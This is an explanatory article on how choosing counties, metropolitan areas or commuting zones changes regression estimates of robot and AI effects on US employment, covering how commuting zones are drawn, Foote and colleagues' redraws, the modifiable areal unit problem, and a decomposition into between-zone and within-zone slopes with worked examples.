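# How the Choice of Geographic Unit Affects Estimates of AI's Labor Market Effects

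## Counties, metropolitan areas, commuting zones and the exposure regression

Economists often study how robots, software and artificial intelligence (AI) affect jobs and wages by comparing places. A machine that replaces welders matters more in a town full of car plants than in a college town, so a researcher can check whether employment and pay fell behind in places with more welders. In US studies, each place is usually a county, a metropolitan area or a commuting zone (a group of counties with many commuters between them).

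Two teams studying the same technology over the same years can get different estimates, even if neither has made an error, when one compares counties and the other compares commuting zones. In *Recalculating*, Foote, Kutzbach and Vilhuber (2017) took a well-known estimate of how Chinese imports affected US manufacturing employment and regrouped the counties into a somewhat different set of commuting zones. The estimated loss was about a quarter smaller, though still statistically significant. Switching from commuting zones to single counties changes the boundaries much more than this regrouping did.

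### The American units and their rough equivalents abroad

Counties are the basic administrative areas of the United States, and federal agencies combine them to form the larger units. The Census Bureau's *Slow Growth Impacts Nation's Largest Counties Hardest* (2026) counts 3,143 counties, plus the District of Columbia. The number changes slightly over time. For example, the Bureau's *Change to County-Equivalents in the State of Connecticut* (2022) replaced that state's eight counties with nine planning regions. Counties cover the whole population but vary greatly in size. Los Angeles County has 9.7 million residents, more than all the counties with fewer than 15,000 people combined. County lines are also political borders, and people commute across them. If a plant closes in one county and half its workers live in the next, a count of jobs by workplace puts the whole loss in the first county,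 while a survey of residents splits it between the two.

A metropolitan area is an urban core and the surrounding counties with close commuting ties to it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defines these areas. Each must contain an urban area of at least 50,000 people, according to the Census Bureau's *About Metropolitan and Micropolitan Statistical Areas*. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Rural Classifications* states that OMB adds an outlying county if at least 25 percent of its workers commute to the central counties, or if commuters from the central counties hold at least 25 percent of its jobs. The United States has 387 metropolitan areas.

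Metropolitan areas include 1,186 counties and leave out 1,958, which have about 46 million residents, or 14 percent of the population, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Core Based Statistical Areas* (2024). OMB also defines 538 micropolitan areas around towns of 10,000 to 50,000 people, but even with these, 1,300 counties belong to no area. If a technology spreads mainly through small-town factories, a study of metropolitan areas will miss much of its effect. The borders also change. In the 2023 revision, 72 counties gained metropolitan status and 52 lost it, so anyone who follows metropolitan areas over decades has to use one year's borders throughout to avoid mistaking the jobs in newly added counties for job growth.

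Commuting zones cover the whole country. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service developed them in the 1980s to study rural labor markets, which the metropolitan map mostly omits. A clustering algorithm groups the counties with the strongest commuting flows between them, and a zone can form without a city at its center. The current version, in the agency's *Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas*, sorts 3,222 counties, including those of Puerto Rico, into 598 zones. Most economists still use the older map of 741 zones for 1990, from Tolbert and Sizer's *U.S. Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas* (1996). Studies that drop Alaska and Hawaii usually report 722 zones.

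Commuting zones cover the whole country, but few people could name the one they live in. A zone may contain a large city or only farm towns, so the USDA Economic Research Service advises users to consider whether two zones are similar enough to compare. The agency also acknowledges that real labor markets overlap, whereas each county can belong to only one zone. For example, someone who lives between two cities may be able to take a job in either.

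Other countries have rough counterparts. British travel-to-work areas, like American commuting zones, are based on commuting data. German districts are administrative areas, so they are closer to counties. The European Union's statistical regions come in several sizes and mostly follow administrative borders. The larger ones can contain many separate labor markets.

### Why compare places at all

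US industry installed most of its robots in the same years that imports from China surged and firms moved work abroad, so a national time series of employment and robots cannot separate the effects of these changes. Researchers can instead compare several hundred local economies, because they were exposed to the same national changes to different degrees.

One alternative is to list the occupations that machines could take over and count the workers in them. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, object that such lists are uninformative about the eventual effect on employment because they omit how other industries and occupations respond. A welder laid off from a plant may find work in a warehouse. Until then, the welder's family eats out less, and a restaurant cuts its hours. Comparing whole local economies captures both responses if the warehouse and the restaurant are in the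 same area as the plant. This is the main argument for units based on commuting. But the difference between units is one of degree, because no border contains every response, and researchers have also used counties, metropolitan areas and whole states as local labor markets.

The basic regression is short:

Δy_c = α + β × E_c + γ × X_c + ε_c

Here c is an area and Δy_c is the change over some period in an outcome such as the area's employment-to-population ratio (the share of residents with a job) or the logarithm of its average wage. E_c is the area's exposure to the technology. X_c holds other characteristics that might affect the outcome, such as residents' age and schooling. The intercept α is the part of the change that all areas share, and ε_c is the part that the other terms don't explain. The coefficient of interest, β, is the difference in Δy_c associated with one extra unit of exposure.

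Every term indexed by c depends on the choice of geographic unit. Switching from commuting zones to counties changes the outcomes, the exposures and the set of areas being compared. The estimate of β also depends on the weights. Without them, Los Angeles County counts as much as a county of 2,000 people, so many researchers weight areas by population.

### How to compute exposure

The obvious measure, the number of robots each area installed, has two problems. The standard robot data are broken down only by country and industry. Local purchases also respond to local conditions. In an example from Acemoglu and Restrepo, a recession in Detroit cuts employment there and also changes how many robots the car plants buy. A regression on actual purchases would therefore mix the effect of robots with the effect of the recession.

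Economists therefore usually predict exposure from the area's mix of industries. They take the growth of the technology in each industry, nationally or abroad, multiply it by that industry's share of local jobs, and add up:

E_c = Σ_i s_ci × g_i

In this formula, s_ci is the share of area c's employment in industry i, and g_i is the industry's gain in robots per thousand workers. If an area has 20 percent of its jobs in an industry that gained 10 robots per thousand workers and 80 percent in industries that gained 0.5, its exposure is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.4. An area with no jobs in the robot-heavy industry has an exposure of 0.5. If β were −0.4 (a made-up value), the predicted change in the employment-to-population ratio would be 0.76 percentage points lower in the first area than in the second (0.4 times the exposure gap of 1.9). For AI, researchers often replace industries with occupations,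 and robot counts with a score for how much of each occupation's work AI could do, but the arithmetic is the same.

This is a shift-share measure, in which the g_i are the shifts and the s_ci are the shares. *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) traces the name to an older technique for splitting a single variable, such as regional income growth, into its components. Many papers call it a "Bartik" measure, after the economist Timothy Bartik. The shares normally come from a year before the technology spread. If they came from a later year, a plant that had already replaced half its workers with the technology would lower its industry's local share, and the area would look less exposed because of the effect being studied.

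A shift-share regression has a causal interpretation only under further assumptions. *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) distinguishes two ways to defend that interpretation. A researcher can argue that the shifts are as good as random, so that, for example, the industries with fast robot growth were not also the ones losing most to imports. This argument needs many industries, because with only a few the result could be a coincidence. Alternatively, the researcher can defend the shares by arguing that areas with different industry mixes would have developed alike without the technology. This is a strong assumption when the areas include Detroit. Neither defense depends on whether the areas are counties or commuting zones, so using smaller areas does not solve the problem if robot-heavy industries were struggling for other reasons.

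The choice of geographic unit changes measured exposure even when the number of robots in each plant stays the same. If the areas with exposures of 2.4 and 0.5 are neighboring counties with equal numbers of jobs, a commuting zone made up of the two has 10 percent of its jobs in the robot-heavy industry and an exposure of 1.45. A county study would treat them as two observations, while a commuting zone study would have only their average.

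### What the coefficient adds up

Automation has opposing effects on employment, and β measures the net result. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, each industry's output requires a range of tasks, and robots become able to do some that workers did before. The resulting fall in demand for labor, called the displacement effect, depends on how much of the work people still did. If robots go from doing none of an industry's tasks to 5 percent of them, the industry needs 5 percent fewer workers for the same output. If robots go from 50 to 55 percent, it needs 10 percent fewer.

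Against this stands a productivity effect. Cheaper production raises output and spending, and with them the demand for labor in tasks that machines cannot do, in the automating industry and elsewhere. How strong it is depends on how much money the robot saves. A robot that costs 95 percent as much as the worker it replaces displaces that worker just as surely as one that costs 40 percent as much, but there is little saving to pass on. In the model, then, automation with small cost savings lowers employment and wages, while large enough savings raise them. (There is also a composition effect, as automating industries grow at the expense of others, which looks minor in the robot data.)

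When demand for labor falls, employers can fill jobs at lower pay, and some people stop working. The effect is mostly on wages if people keep working almost regardless of pay, and mostly on the employment ratio if they leave work readily. A study that measures only one of these outcomes can therefore miss much of the effect.

A local regression measures how a more exposed area fared relative to a less exposed one. The aggregate effect, the change in national employment or wages, also includes whatever the technology did to all areas alike, which the intercept α absorbs along with every other national trend. Suppose the employment ratio fell by one point in exposed areas relative to unexposed ones. β would be the same whether exposed areas lost a point while the rest did not change, exposed areas did not change while the rest gained a point from cheaper goods, or exposed areas lost two points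 while the rest lost one. The national outcome would differ in each case. *Regional Data in Macroeconomics* (Chodorow-Reich, 2020) attributes the gap between local and aggregate effects to spillovers between areas that are large in total, and to national variables, such as interest rates, that respond to a national shock but not to a local one. Economic theory can sometimes show the direction of the spillovers and put a bound on the gap. Acemoglu and Restrepo also modeled the trade between commuting zones. They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points relative to a zone with no exposure, but lowered the national ratio by only about 0.2 points, because buyers everywhere gained from cheaper goods and the income from capital was spread across the country. The 0.2 estimate depends on the assumptions of their trade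 model as well as on the regression.

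## How commuting zones are drawn and what redrawing them does to estimates

Tolbert and Sizer drew the 741 commuting zones that most US studies use from survey estimates of commuting. They used a formula to measure how closely two counties are tied, an algorithm to merge counties, a cutoff to stop the merging, and some adjustments by hand. A different choice at any of these steps would have put some counties in other zones.

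### From commuting flows to 741 zones

The commuting data come from the 1990 census. Its long questionnaire, which went to about one household in six, asked employed people where they had worked the week before. The Census Bureau used the answers to estimate how many residents of each county worked in every other county. Because the question covers a single week, the answers also include business trips. In Sabine Parish, Louisiana, which Tolbert and Sizer use as an illustration, 5,905 of 7,401 workers had jobs in the parish and 264 in neighboring De Soto Parish, but nine had apparently worked in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina.

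For each pair of counties, i and j, Tolbert and Sizer computed a "distance" that measures commuting and has nothing to do with miles:

D_ij = 1 − (f_ij + f_ji) / min(L_i, L_j)

Here f_ij is the number of people who live in county i and work in county j, f_ji is the flow in the other direction, and L is the number of workers who live in a county. A distance near 0 means heavy commuting between the two counties, and a distance of 1 means none. Suppose county A has 40,000 resident workers and county B has 10,000. If 2,000 people commute from B to A and 500 from A to B, the distance is 1 − 2,500/10,000 = 0.75.

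Dividing by the larger labor force would give a distance of 0.94 for the same pair. Tolbert and Sizer divided by the smaller one because they mainly wanted to describe rural labor markets. A small county that sends many of its workers to a city depends on that city, even if those workers fill only a few percent of the city's jobs. In one of their examples, nearly half of a county's 51,991 workers commute to a neighbor with 316,170 workers, and the distance is only 0.326.

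The next step is a standard algorithm called average-linkage clustering. Each county starts as its own group. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups and recomputes the distances from the new group to all the others. The distance between two groups is the average distance over all pairs of counties with one county in each group. For example, if counties A and B merge, and county C has a distance of 0.99 to A and 0.85 to B, its distance to the merged group is 0.92.

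This average counts every county equally, whatever its population, so a county's weak ties to several counties can outweigh its strong tie to a large one. In Tolbert and Sizer's twelve-county example, one county sends a fifth of its 28,748 workers to the large county at the center of the region, yet it ends up as a zone of its own. By the time the algorithm reaches it, the large county has already merged with four others, and the outlying county exchanges only about 500 commuters with those four.

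Without a stopping rule, the algorithm would keep merging groups until the whole country was one group. Tolbert and Sizer stopped it at an average distance of 0.98 because experiments with this value had given "reasonable and consistent results". A higher cutoff would have produced fewer and larger zones. The software rescales the distances before merging, so 0.98 doesn't mean that 2 percent of workers commute between two groups. Foote and colleagues point out that, because of the rescaling, the cutoff also represents somewhat different amounts of commuting in different parts of the country.

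It differs by region because Tolbert and Sizer ran the algorithm six times, on six overlapping groups of states. When they drew the first version of the zones from the 1980 census, their computer could handle a table of at most 1,000 counties on each side. This limit no longer applied to the 1990 version, but they kept the regions to make the two maps comparable. The regions also excluded very long commutes and kept the large counties of the West apart from the small ones in the East.

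Because the regions overlapped by whole states, many counties appeared in two or more runs and could be grouped differently in each, so someone had to choose which grouping to use. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, a researcher at the agency also moved counties that the algorithm seemed to have misplaced. The agency thinks these changes probably improved the map, but the researcher didn't record the rules for making them, so nobody can reproduce the 1990 zones exactly.

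The 741 zones contain 4.2 counties on average, and 62 of them are single counties. The smallest had 1,324 residents in 1990, while the Los Angeles zone had 14.5 million. No metropolitan area falls within 483 of the zones, and in seven cases zone borders split a metropolitan area in two. A researcher who switches from metropolitan areas to commuting zones therefore adds the rural counties and regroups some of the urban ones.

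### Other maps from the same data

Foote and colleagues tried to rebuild the 1990 zones from the same commuting data, using a single national run and no manual adjustments. Tolbert and Sizer had also made a national run late in their project and reported results very similar to those from the six regions. But when Foote and colleagues set the cutoff to produce about as many zones as the original map, one leftover group of counties stretched across many states. It broke up only at a lower cutoff, which produced 810 zones. Only 16 of these were single counties, compared with 62 in the original.

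Foote and colleagues then tested how much the cutoff affects the number of zones. Raising it by 0.001, from 0.9418 to 0.9428, removed 19 zones, and lowering it by the same amount added 17, a change of more than 2 percent in each case. (The 2017 draft gives 0.9365 as the cutoff for the 810 zones, but centers this test on 0.9418.) They found nothing in the data that favors one cutoff over another, because the number of zones falls steadily as the cutoff rises.

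The commuting data are another source of uncertainty because they are survey estimates. In the American Community Survey, which replaced the long census questionnaire after 2000, the margin of error averages 1.4 times the flow for flows of fewer than 100 commuters, compared with about 4 percent of the flow for those above 10,000. The small flows determine which zone many rural counties join. An early merger also affects all the later ones, so an error in one county can change zones elsewhere.

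Foote and colleagues simulated the error in the commuting flows to see how much it matters. The 1990 census published no margins of error, so they applied those from the 2009–2013 American Community Survey to 1990 flows of similar size. In each of 1,000 runs, they added a random error to each flow, set any negative result to zero, recomputed the distances and reran the clustering with the same cutoff.

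In the 2017 draft, more than 5 percent of the US population, on average, lived in a county that changed zones when the commuting figures changed. In the version that Foote and colleagues published in 2021, the median share is almost 5 percent with commuting data for 2009–2013 and lower with the 1990 data. Moving a county to another zone can change measured exposure substantially. In the earlier example, two equal-sized counties with exposures of 2.4 and 0.5 form a zone with an exposure of 1.45. If a redraw assigns the second county to another zone, the first zone's exposure rises to 2.4, even though the number of robots in each county is the same.

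The simulated error is probably larger than the real error in the 1990 data. The American Community Survey samples about one household in fifty each year, so five years of data cover fewer households than the census's one in six. Setting negative flows to zero also adds commuters on balance, which makes counties look more connected and the redrawn zones too large. But Foote and colleagues drew the errors for different flows independently, which by their own account understates the uncertainty, and they never added commuters where the census had recorded none. The exact share is uncertain, but the zones have a margin of error that the published map doesn't show.

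### The test on Chinese imports

Misplacing a few counties matters only if it changes the estimates. Foote and colleagues checked whether it does, using David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson's estimate of job losses from Chinese imports. That estimate uses a shift-share measure of exposure, with import growth in place of robot growth.

Foote and colleagues first reproduced the result for 1990–2000 with their own county data. On the original 741 zones, they estimated a coefficient of −0.87, against −0.89 in the original study, so the change of data made almost no difference. They then kept the data and replaced only the zones:

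| Zones | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original 741 zones | −0.87 | 0.12 |
| Replicated 810 zones | −0.66 | 0.11 |

Both coefficients are far from zero, and Foote and colleagues call them similar in size. That seems fair if the question is whether imports reduced manufacturing employment, but the difference matters more if the question is how many jobs were lost. A defensible redrawing of the zones moved the estimate by 0.22, almost as far as the edge of the first estimate's usual 95 percent confidence interval, which extends 0.24 in each direction. The replicated zones are also smaller on average than the originals, so the comparison mixes the effects of zone size and border placement.

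The estimated effect of imports on manufacturing employment, however, remained statistically significant in nearly all of the 1,000 redraws. For each redraw, Foote and colleagues computed the t-statistic, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. A value below −1.96 counts as significant at the 5 percent level. The middle 95 percent of the values were all below −1.96, and most were further from zero than the one from the published commuting figures. Survey error in the commuting data therefore doesn't explain away the finding that imports reduced manufacturing employment.

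Foote and colleagues also varied the cutoff between 0.90 and 0.97, and the coefficient moved up and down with it. This is partly due to the unit of measurement. When zones merge, their exposures average out, so a one-unit difference in exposure between zones can be common on one map and rare on another. For this reason they also reported the effect of moving from a zone at the 25th percentile of exposure to one at the 75th. This is a better way to compare estimates from different maps, because it measures how much worse a fairly exposed area did than a lightly exposed one.

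All of this evidence is about trade, and the same regrouping could have a larger or smaller effect on an estimate for robots or AI, depending on which counties are exposed and where the zone borders run. Moving a county with a car plant to another zone changes the average exposure very little if its neighbors also have car plants, but can change it a lot if they are farm counties. There is also no general reason for the estimate to shrink, as the trade estimate did.

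Foote and colleagues advise researchers to repeat their regressions on many redrawn maps and to report results for a range of cutoffs. They posted files that assign every county to a zone in each redraw, so a researcher with county data can do this without the 56 hours of computing.

### The later maps and the survival of the 1990 zones

The USDA Economic Research Service has published four maps, each based on a different decade's commuting data:

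| Year of commuting data | Zones | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 764 | Clustering, then adjustments by hand |
| 1990 | 741 | Clustering, then adjustments by hand |
| 2000 | 709 | Clustering only |
| 2020 | 598 | Clustering, with a rule that each zone must be contiguous; includes Puerto Rico |

The number of zones has fallen partly because more people work outside their home county. Tolbert and Sizer saw signs of this in the number of single-county zones, which dropped from 88 in 1980 to 62 in 1990 under the same cutoff. But the methods also changed, so the changes in these counts don't reflect commuting alone.

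The agency published no map for 2010. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University drew one, and redrew the 1990 and 2000 zones with the same method so that the three could be compared. They used a cutoff of 0.977 because it came closest to reproducing the official 1990 map. The agency adopted their method for 2020, so the new zones are fully reproducible. Their size still depends on the judgment in the 1980s that a cutoff of 0.98 looked reasonable.

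Without correction, the algorithm can group counties that are far apart. The preliminary 2020 map, which the USDA Economic Research Service released in August 2025, put San Diego County in a zone with three counties near Lake Tahoe, about nine hours away by car. Another zone joined a county in Montana to three areas in Alaska. The final map prevents this by requiring the counties in a zone to touch each other. This doesn't guarantee strong ties, since the preliminary map also had weakly connected counties inside contiguous zones. The agency therefore publishes "containment" measures with the final map, which help users judge how well a zone represents the labor market of each of its counties.

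Many economists still use the 1990 commuting zones rather than newer ones. Tolbert and Sizer drew the 1990 zones to update those from 1980. Some of their colleagues wanted to keep the 1980 zones because researchers knew them and had built large amounts of data around them, but Tolbert and Sizer decided that current commuting patterns mattered more. Keeping the same zones still has advantages. A new estimate is easier to compare with earlier ones if both use the same areas, and a study that covers several decades needs constant borders.

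Old borders have another advantage for studies of automation. Suppose robots replace most of the workers at a plant, and some of those workers start commuting to jobs in the next county. A later map might merge the two counties as a result, and its borders would then partly reflect the effect the researcher wants to measure. The 1990 zones avoid this problem for robots installed after 1990, just as industry shares from an early year do.

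Better data is another argument for older zones. *When to use commuting zones?* (2022), a comparison of counties and commuting zones, uses the 2000 map because that year's census still included the long questionnaire, which reached one in six housing units overall and one in two in rural areas. The newer maps rely on the smaller American Community Survey. According to the article, the zones also change little from one version to the next. That may be true of the borders, but in the trade test, a fairly modest regrouping still moved a coefficient by a quarter.

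The San Francisco Fed's *Measuring Labor Market Similarities in Nearby Regions* (2025) found that employment growth in neighboring counties has become more similar over time, as ties across county lines have grown. Some 1990 commuting zone borders may therefore now split a single labor market. This is a bigger concern for research on generative AI, which spread more than three decades after the 1990 census, than for research on the robots of the 1990s.

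The newest map is not an obvious replacement, however. It uses commuting data for 2016–2020, and remote work has since changed where many people do their jobs. Fowler's *New Commuting Zone delineation for the U.S. based on 2020 data* adds quality measures to the Penn State version, partly because the pandemic may have made commuting a poorer guide to labor markets. Someone who goes to an office in another county once a week has a weaker commuting tie to that county than a daily commuter, but is just as exposed if the employer cuts jobs. AI can do much of the work in many such office jobs, so the problem affects the workers that AI studies are about. Until there is a better map, it makes sense to report regression results for both the 1990 and the 2020 zones.

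### Bartik's proposal to use job spillovers

All these maps use commuting to approximate how far a gain or loss of jobs in one place affects workers in others. The USDA Economic Research Service acknowledges that the zones' creators never defined exactly what they meant by a labor market, which makes it hard to say whether any version of the map is right. Better borders also can't remove the overlap between labor markets. For example, Princeton, New Jersey, sends commuters to both New York and Philadelphia (Monte, Redding and Rossi-Hansberg 2017).

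Bartik (2021), in *Measuring Local Job Distress*, found large spillovers between counties in the same commuting zone. Bartik (2024), in *Local Labor Markets Should Be Redefined*, uses new estimates of such spillovers to draw the borders of local labor markets. The paper first estimates how a change in the number of jobs in one county affects the employment rates of nearby counties, then groups counties so that these effects stay inside the group as far as possible.

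This goal alone would lead to enormous areas, because a larger area always contains at least as many spillovers as a smaller one. Bartik therefore balances the total spillovers an area captures against the average size of the effects within it. Suppose a new factory in one county strongly raises employment in a second county and barely affects a third. Adding the second county captures much more of the effect, but adding the third captures only slightly more and lowers the average, so it may be better to leave the third out.

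Bartik calls the resulting areas "spillover-defined local labor markets" and finds that they capture spillovers and commuting better than existing definitions without becoming too large. They also more closely match the areas that local planners already use. This matters to Bartik because the main purpose of the new areas is to direct aid to places with too few jobs. According to the Upjohn Institute's *New labor market definition centers on how job changes spill over*, official definitions are often too large or too poorly drawn for this purpose. Equitable Growth's *Federal and state governments can help solve the employment problems of people* (2025), which Bartik also wrote, lists the new areas alongside metropolitan areas and commuting zones as possible definitions of a local labor market.

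For research on automation, the proposal offers a clear criterion, which is to group counties that affect each other so that the areas being compared mostly don't. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give total spillovers and how much to give their average size, and this choice affects the size of the areas much as the 0.98 cutoff does. The spillovers are also estimated with error, and a typical change in local jobs may spread differently from one caused by robots or AI. If an insurance company automates its claims department, for example, the laid-off staff may look for work across a wider area than factory workers would. Bartik has published a file that assigns each county to one of the new areas, so researchers with county data can check whether using these areas changes their estimates.

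## How merging areas changes a regression coefficient

When Foote and colleagues regrouped counties into slightly different zones, their estimate of job losses from trade shrank by a quarter. Geographers call this dependence on boundaries the modifiable areal unit problem. The areas are "modifiable" because someone could have drawn their borders differently. Gehlke and Biehl described the problem in 1934, and Openshaw and Taylor named it in 1979.

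The problem has two parts. The scale effect is the change in a result when a researcher merges small areas into larger ones. The zoning effect is the change when the number of areas stays about the same but the borders move. In *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, Wong (2004) illustrates the zoning effect with two official maps of the United States: the Census Bureau's nine divisions and the Environmental Protection Agency's ten regions. The two effects usually occur together. In *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025) point out that changing the size of areas also changes where their borders run. A switch from counties to commuting zones therefore involves both effects.

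Openshaw and Taylor demonstrated the problem with the 99 counties of Iowa. Across counties, the Republican share of the 1968 presidential vote had a correlation of 0.35 with the share of residents over 65. They then had a computer merge neighboring counties at random, thousands of times, and recalculated the correlation on each map. A 2026 rerun of the experiment used slightly different data, with a county correlation of 0.22, and drew 1,000 random maps for each number of zones:

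| Number of zones | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 48 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.35 | −0.02 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.59 | −0.36 | 0.99 |

The average correlation rises as the zones get larger, which is the scale effect. UCGIS's *Problems of Scale and Zoning* describes stronger associations among larger units as the usual pattern. The range of correlations within each row is the zoning effect. When there are 24 zones, each has about four counties, as in the 1990 map of commuting zones, and the correlation can be anything from zero to strong. A national study is less fragile because it has hundreds of zones, whereas a correlation based on 24 points is erratic on any map. Real commuting zones also follow commuting patterns, while the Iowa zones were random.

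### Evidence on how much the units matter

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is for regressions. In *The modifiable areal unit problem in multivariate statistical analysis*, Fotheringham and Wong (1991) estimated regressions with several explanatory variables on census data for Buffalo and concluded that the effects of changing the geographic units are "essentially unpredictable".

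Briant, Combes and Lafourcade (2010), in *Dots to boxes*, were much less worried about the choice of areas. They divided France into areas in several ways and repeated three standard exercises on each, measuring how concentrated industries are, how much density raises productivity, and what determines trade between areas. The results depended somewhat on the size of the areas, much less on their shape, and most on the specification, meaning which variables the regression includes.

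Research on density shows how large specification errors can be. Simple comparisons between places typically suggest that doubling an area's density raises productivity by 3 to 5 percent. But dense cities also attract more skilled workers, and when researchers account for this by following the same people as they move, the estimate often falls to between 1 and 2 percent. In the French wage regressions, changing the size of the areas mattered about a tenth as much as errors of this kind.

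The French result doesn't hold everywhere. Pablo-Marti (2009) used five divisions of Spain to estimate what attracts new firms to an area, and found the results very sensitive to the choice of division. Coughlin and Novy (2021), in *Estimating Border Effects*, found that larger regions and countries appear to have smaller border effects (reductions in trade caused by a border). Merging two regions turns the trade between them into internal trade, which changes the outcome being measured.

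Lee, Rogers and Soifer reanalyzed a study of the Brexit referendum that had found more support for leaving the European Union in regions more exposed to imports. When they used larger statistical regions, the association was no longer statistically significant in some models. In one setting of their simulations on artificial grids, nearly a third of the pairs of maps gave inconsistent results. However, all these inconsistencies were in statistical significance, which can differ even when two estimates are almost equal.

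Briant and colleagues found that the size of the areas matters most when they are large, or when the researcher aggregates the outcome differently from the explanatory variables. Studies of robots mostly avoid this difference in aggregation, since employment rates and exposure are both local averages. Large areas are harder to avoid, because big cities have very large commuting zones.

### When the unit makes no difference

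Reynolds writes in *The Effect of Aggregation On Univariate Statistics* that general mathematical results about merging areas require conditions that real data seldom meet, so most research on the problem is experimental. But for the slope of a simple regression, algebra shows exactly where any difference between the county and zone estimates comes from.

Suppose that one more unit of exposure changes employment by the same amount, β, in every county i:

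Δy_i = α + β × E_i + ε_i

Averaging both sides over the counties in zone z gives

Δy_z = α + β × E_z + ε_z

where each term is now a zone average. The coefficient is still β, so a county study and a commuting zone study should find the same effect, apart from chance. This requires several conditions:

- The effect is linear and the same everywhere.
- There are no spillovers, so exposure in one county doesn't affect employment in another.
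- There are no confounders at either level. The other influences on employment, ε, are unrelated to exposure both among the counties of a zone and among zones.
- The researcher uses the same weights to average exposure and employment.

The researcher also has to measure exposure accurately. If the estimates differ by more than chance, at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

### The between-zone and within-zone slopes

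A county's exposure can differ from the national average because its whole zone is more or less exposed, or because the county differs from its neighbors in the zone:

E_i − E = (E_z − E) + (E_i − E_z)

Here E without a subscript is the national average. Squaring both sides and taking the weighted average over all counties gives the variance of exposure, V. The product of the two terms on the right drops out, because the deviations from a zone's own average add up to zero within that zone. What remains is a between-zone variance and a within-zone variance:

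V = V_B + V_W

The covariance of exposure with employment changes splits in the same way, into C_B + C_W. A regression slope is the covariance divided by the variance, so

C / V = (V_B / V) × (C_B / V_B) + (V_W / V) × (C_W / V_W)

In words:

county slope = (between-zone share of exposure variance × between-zone slope) + (within-zone share × within-zone slope)

A county regression mixes the between-zone slope, which compares zone averages with each other, and the within-zone slope, which compares counties in the same zone. Merging counties into commuting zones removes all the differences inside each zone, so a commuting zone regression keeps only the between-zone slope.

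The formula also implies that the zone slope minus the county slope equals the within-zone share of the variance in exposure times the difference between the zone slope and the within-zone slope. If neighboring counties have nearly the same exposure, that share is small and the choice of unit has little effect, even if the slopes differ. The choice has no effect when the slopes are equal, even if much of the variance is within zones. This helps explain why maps in the Iowa rerun that removed similar amounts of variation could produce very different correlations.

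How much variance merging removes depends on how similar neighboring areas are. In simulations by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), merging areas had little effect on averages but a strong effect on variances, which also depended on this initial similarity. Car plants and their suppliers tend to cluster in the same regions, so much of the variation in robot exposure probably remains after merging. Exposure to a technology used mainly in offices might vary more between a city and its suburbs, in which case merging them would remove more of the variation.

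Anyone with county data can estimate the within-zone slope by giving each zone its own intercept in the county regression. When the regression includes control variables, the formula applies to the part of exposure that the controls don't predict. It then only approximates the gap between two published estimates, because the controls' coefficients can also differ between counties and zones.

### An example with four counties

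Take four counties of equal size, two in zone A and two in zone B:

| County | Zone | Exposure | Change in employment ratio (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | A | 2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | B | 4 | −2.5 |
| 4 | B | 6 | −2.5 |

Average exposure is 1 in zone A and 5 in zone B. Employment fell by 2 points more in zone B, so the zone slope is −2/4 = −0.5. Within each zone, the more exposed county had the same employment change as the less exposed one, so the within-zone slope is 0.

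The squared deviations of the four exposures from their average of 3 are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. If each county had its zone's average exposure instead, the squared deviations would be 4 each, or 16 in total. The between-zone share is therefore 16/20 = 0.8, and the county slope is

0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.4

Two researchers could use the same four counties, make no mistakes, and report different losses per unit of exposure, one of 0.5 points and the other of 0.4. County 1 lost as many jobs as county 2 even though it had no exposure. Commuting between the two counties could explain this. If so, the zone slope is the better measure of what happened to the local labor market.

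The same counties also show the zoning effect. Suppose a different map puts counties 1 and 3 in one zone and counties 2 and 4 in the other. The average exposures are now 2 and 4, but employment fell by 1.5 points in both zones, so the zone slope is 0. The county slope is still −0.4, because no county has changed. On this map the between-zone share is only 0.2, and the within-zone slope is −0.5. Both maps have two zones of two counties, but a researcher using the second would conclude that the technology had no effect.

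### Other reasons for a gap

Noisy data, like commuting, can make the county slope closer to zero than the zone slope. If a survey reaches one worker in fifty, a county with 2,000 workers has 40 respondents, and one car worker more or less among them changes the car industry's share by 2.5 percentage points. Random errors like this increase the spread of measured exposure without changing employment, which pulls the slope toward zero.

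Suppose the true effect is −0.5 everywhere, true exposure has a variance of 4 across counties, and the errors in measuring exposure have a variance of 1. The estimated county slope is then −0.5 × 4/5 = −0.4, the same as in the four-county example. Merging the counties into equal groups of four reduces the error variance to 0.25 if the errors are independent. The variance of true exposure falls proportionally less if neighbors are similar, say to 3.2. The zone slope is then −0.5 × 3.2/3.45, or about −0.46. Errors bias the slope most within zones, where the variance of true exposure is only 0.8 and the error variance is 0.75. The within-zone slope is about −0.26, and a researcher could easily mistake its difference from the zone slope for evidence of spillovers, when it comes from measurement error.

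One way to check for noise is to drop the smallest counties. If the slope gets steeper, noise is a likely reason, although the effect could also be stronger in larger counties. Errors about location cause similar trouble. If a company reports all its workers at its head office, a county study puts some of them in the wrong place, but a zone study doesn't as long as the office and the plants are in the same zone. Merging doesn't help with errors that all the counties share, such as a wrong national figure for an industry's robots.

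The two slopes can also differ because the effect varies from place to place. A regression gives more weight to places with a wide spread of exposure. Suppose one zone has counties with exposures of 0 and 6, and another has counties with 2 and 4. The variance of exposure is nine times as large in the first zone, so with counties of equal size, the first zone counts nine times as much in the within-zone slope. Both zones have an average exposure of 3, so comparing them in a zone regression provides no information about the effect.

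When the effect of exposure is nonlinear, like the displacement effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, two zones with the same average exposure can have different average employment losses. Suppose the loss in each area is 0.1 times the square of its exposure. The average loss is then 1.8 points in the zone with exposures of 0 and 6, but only 1 point in the zone with exposures of 2 and 4. A researcher who saw only zone data would have to attribute the difference to something other than average exposure.

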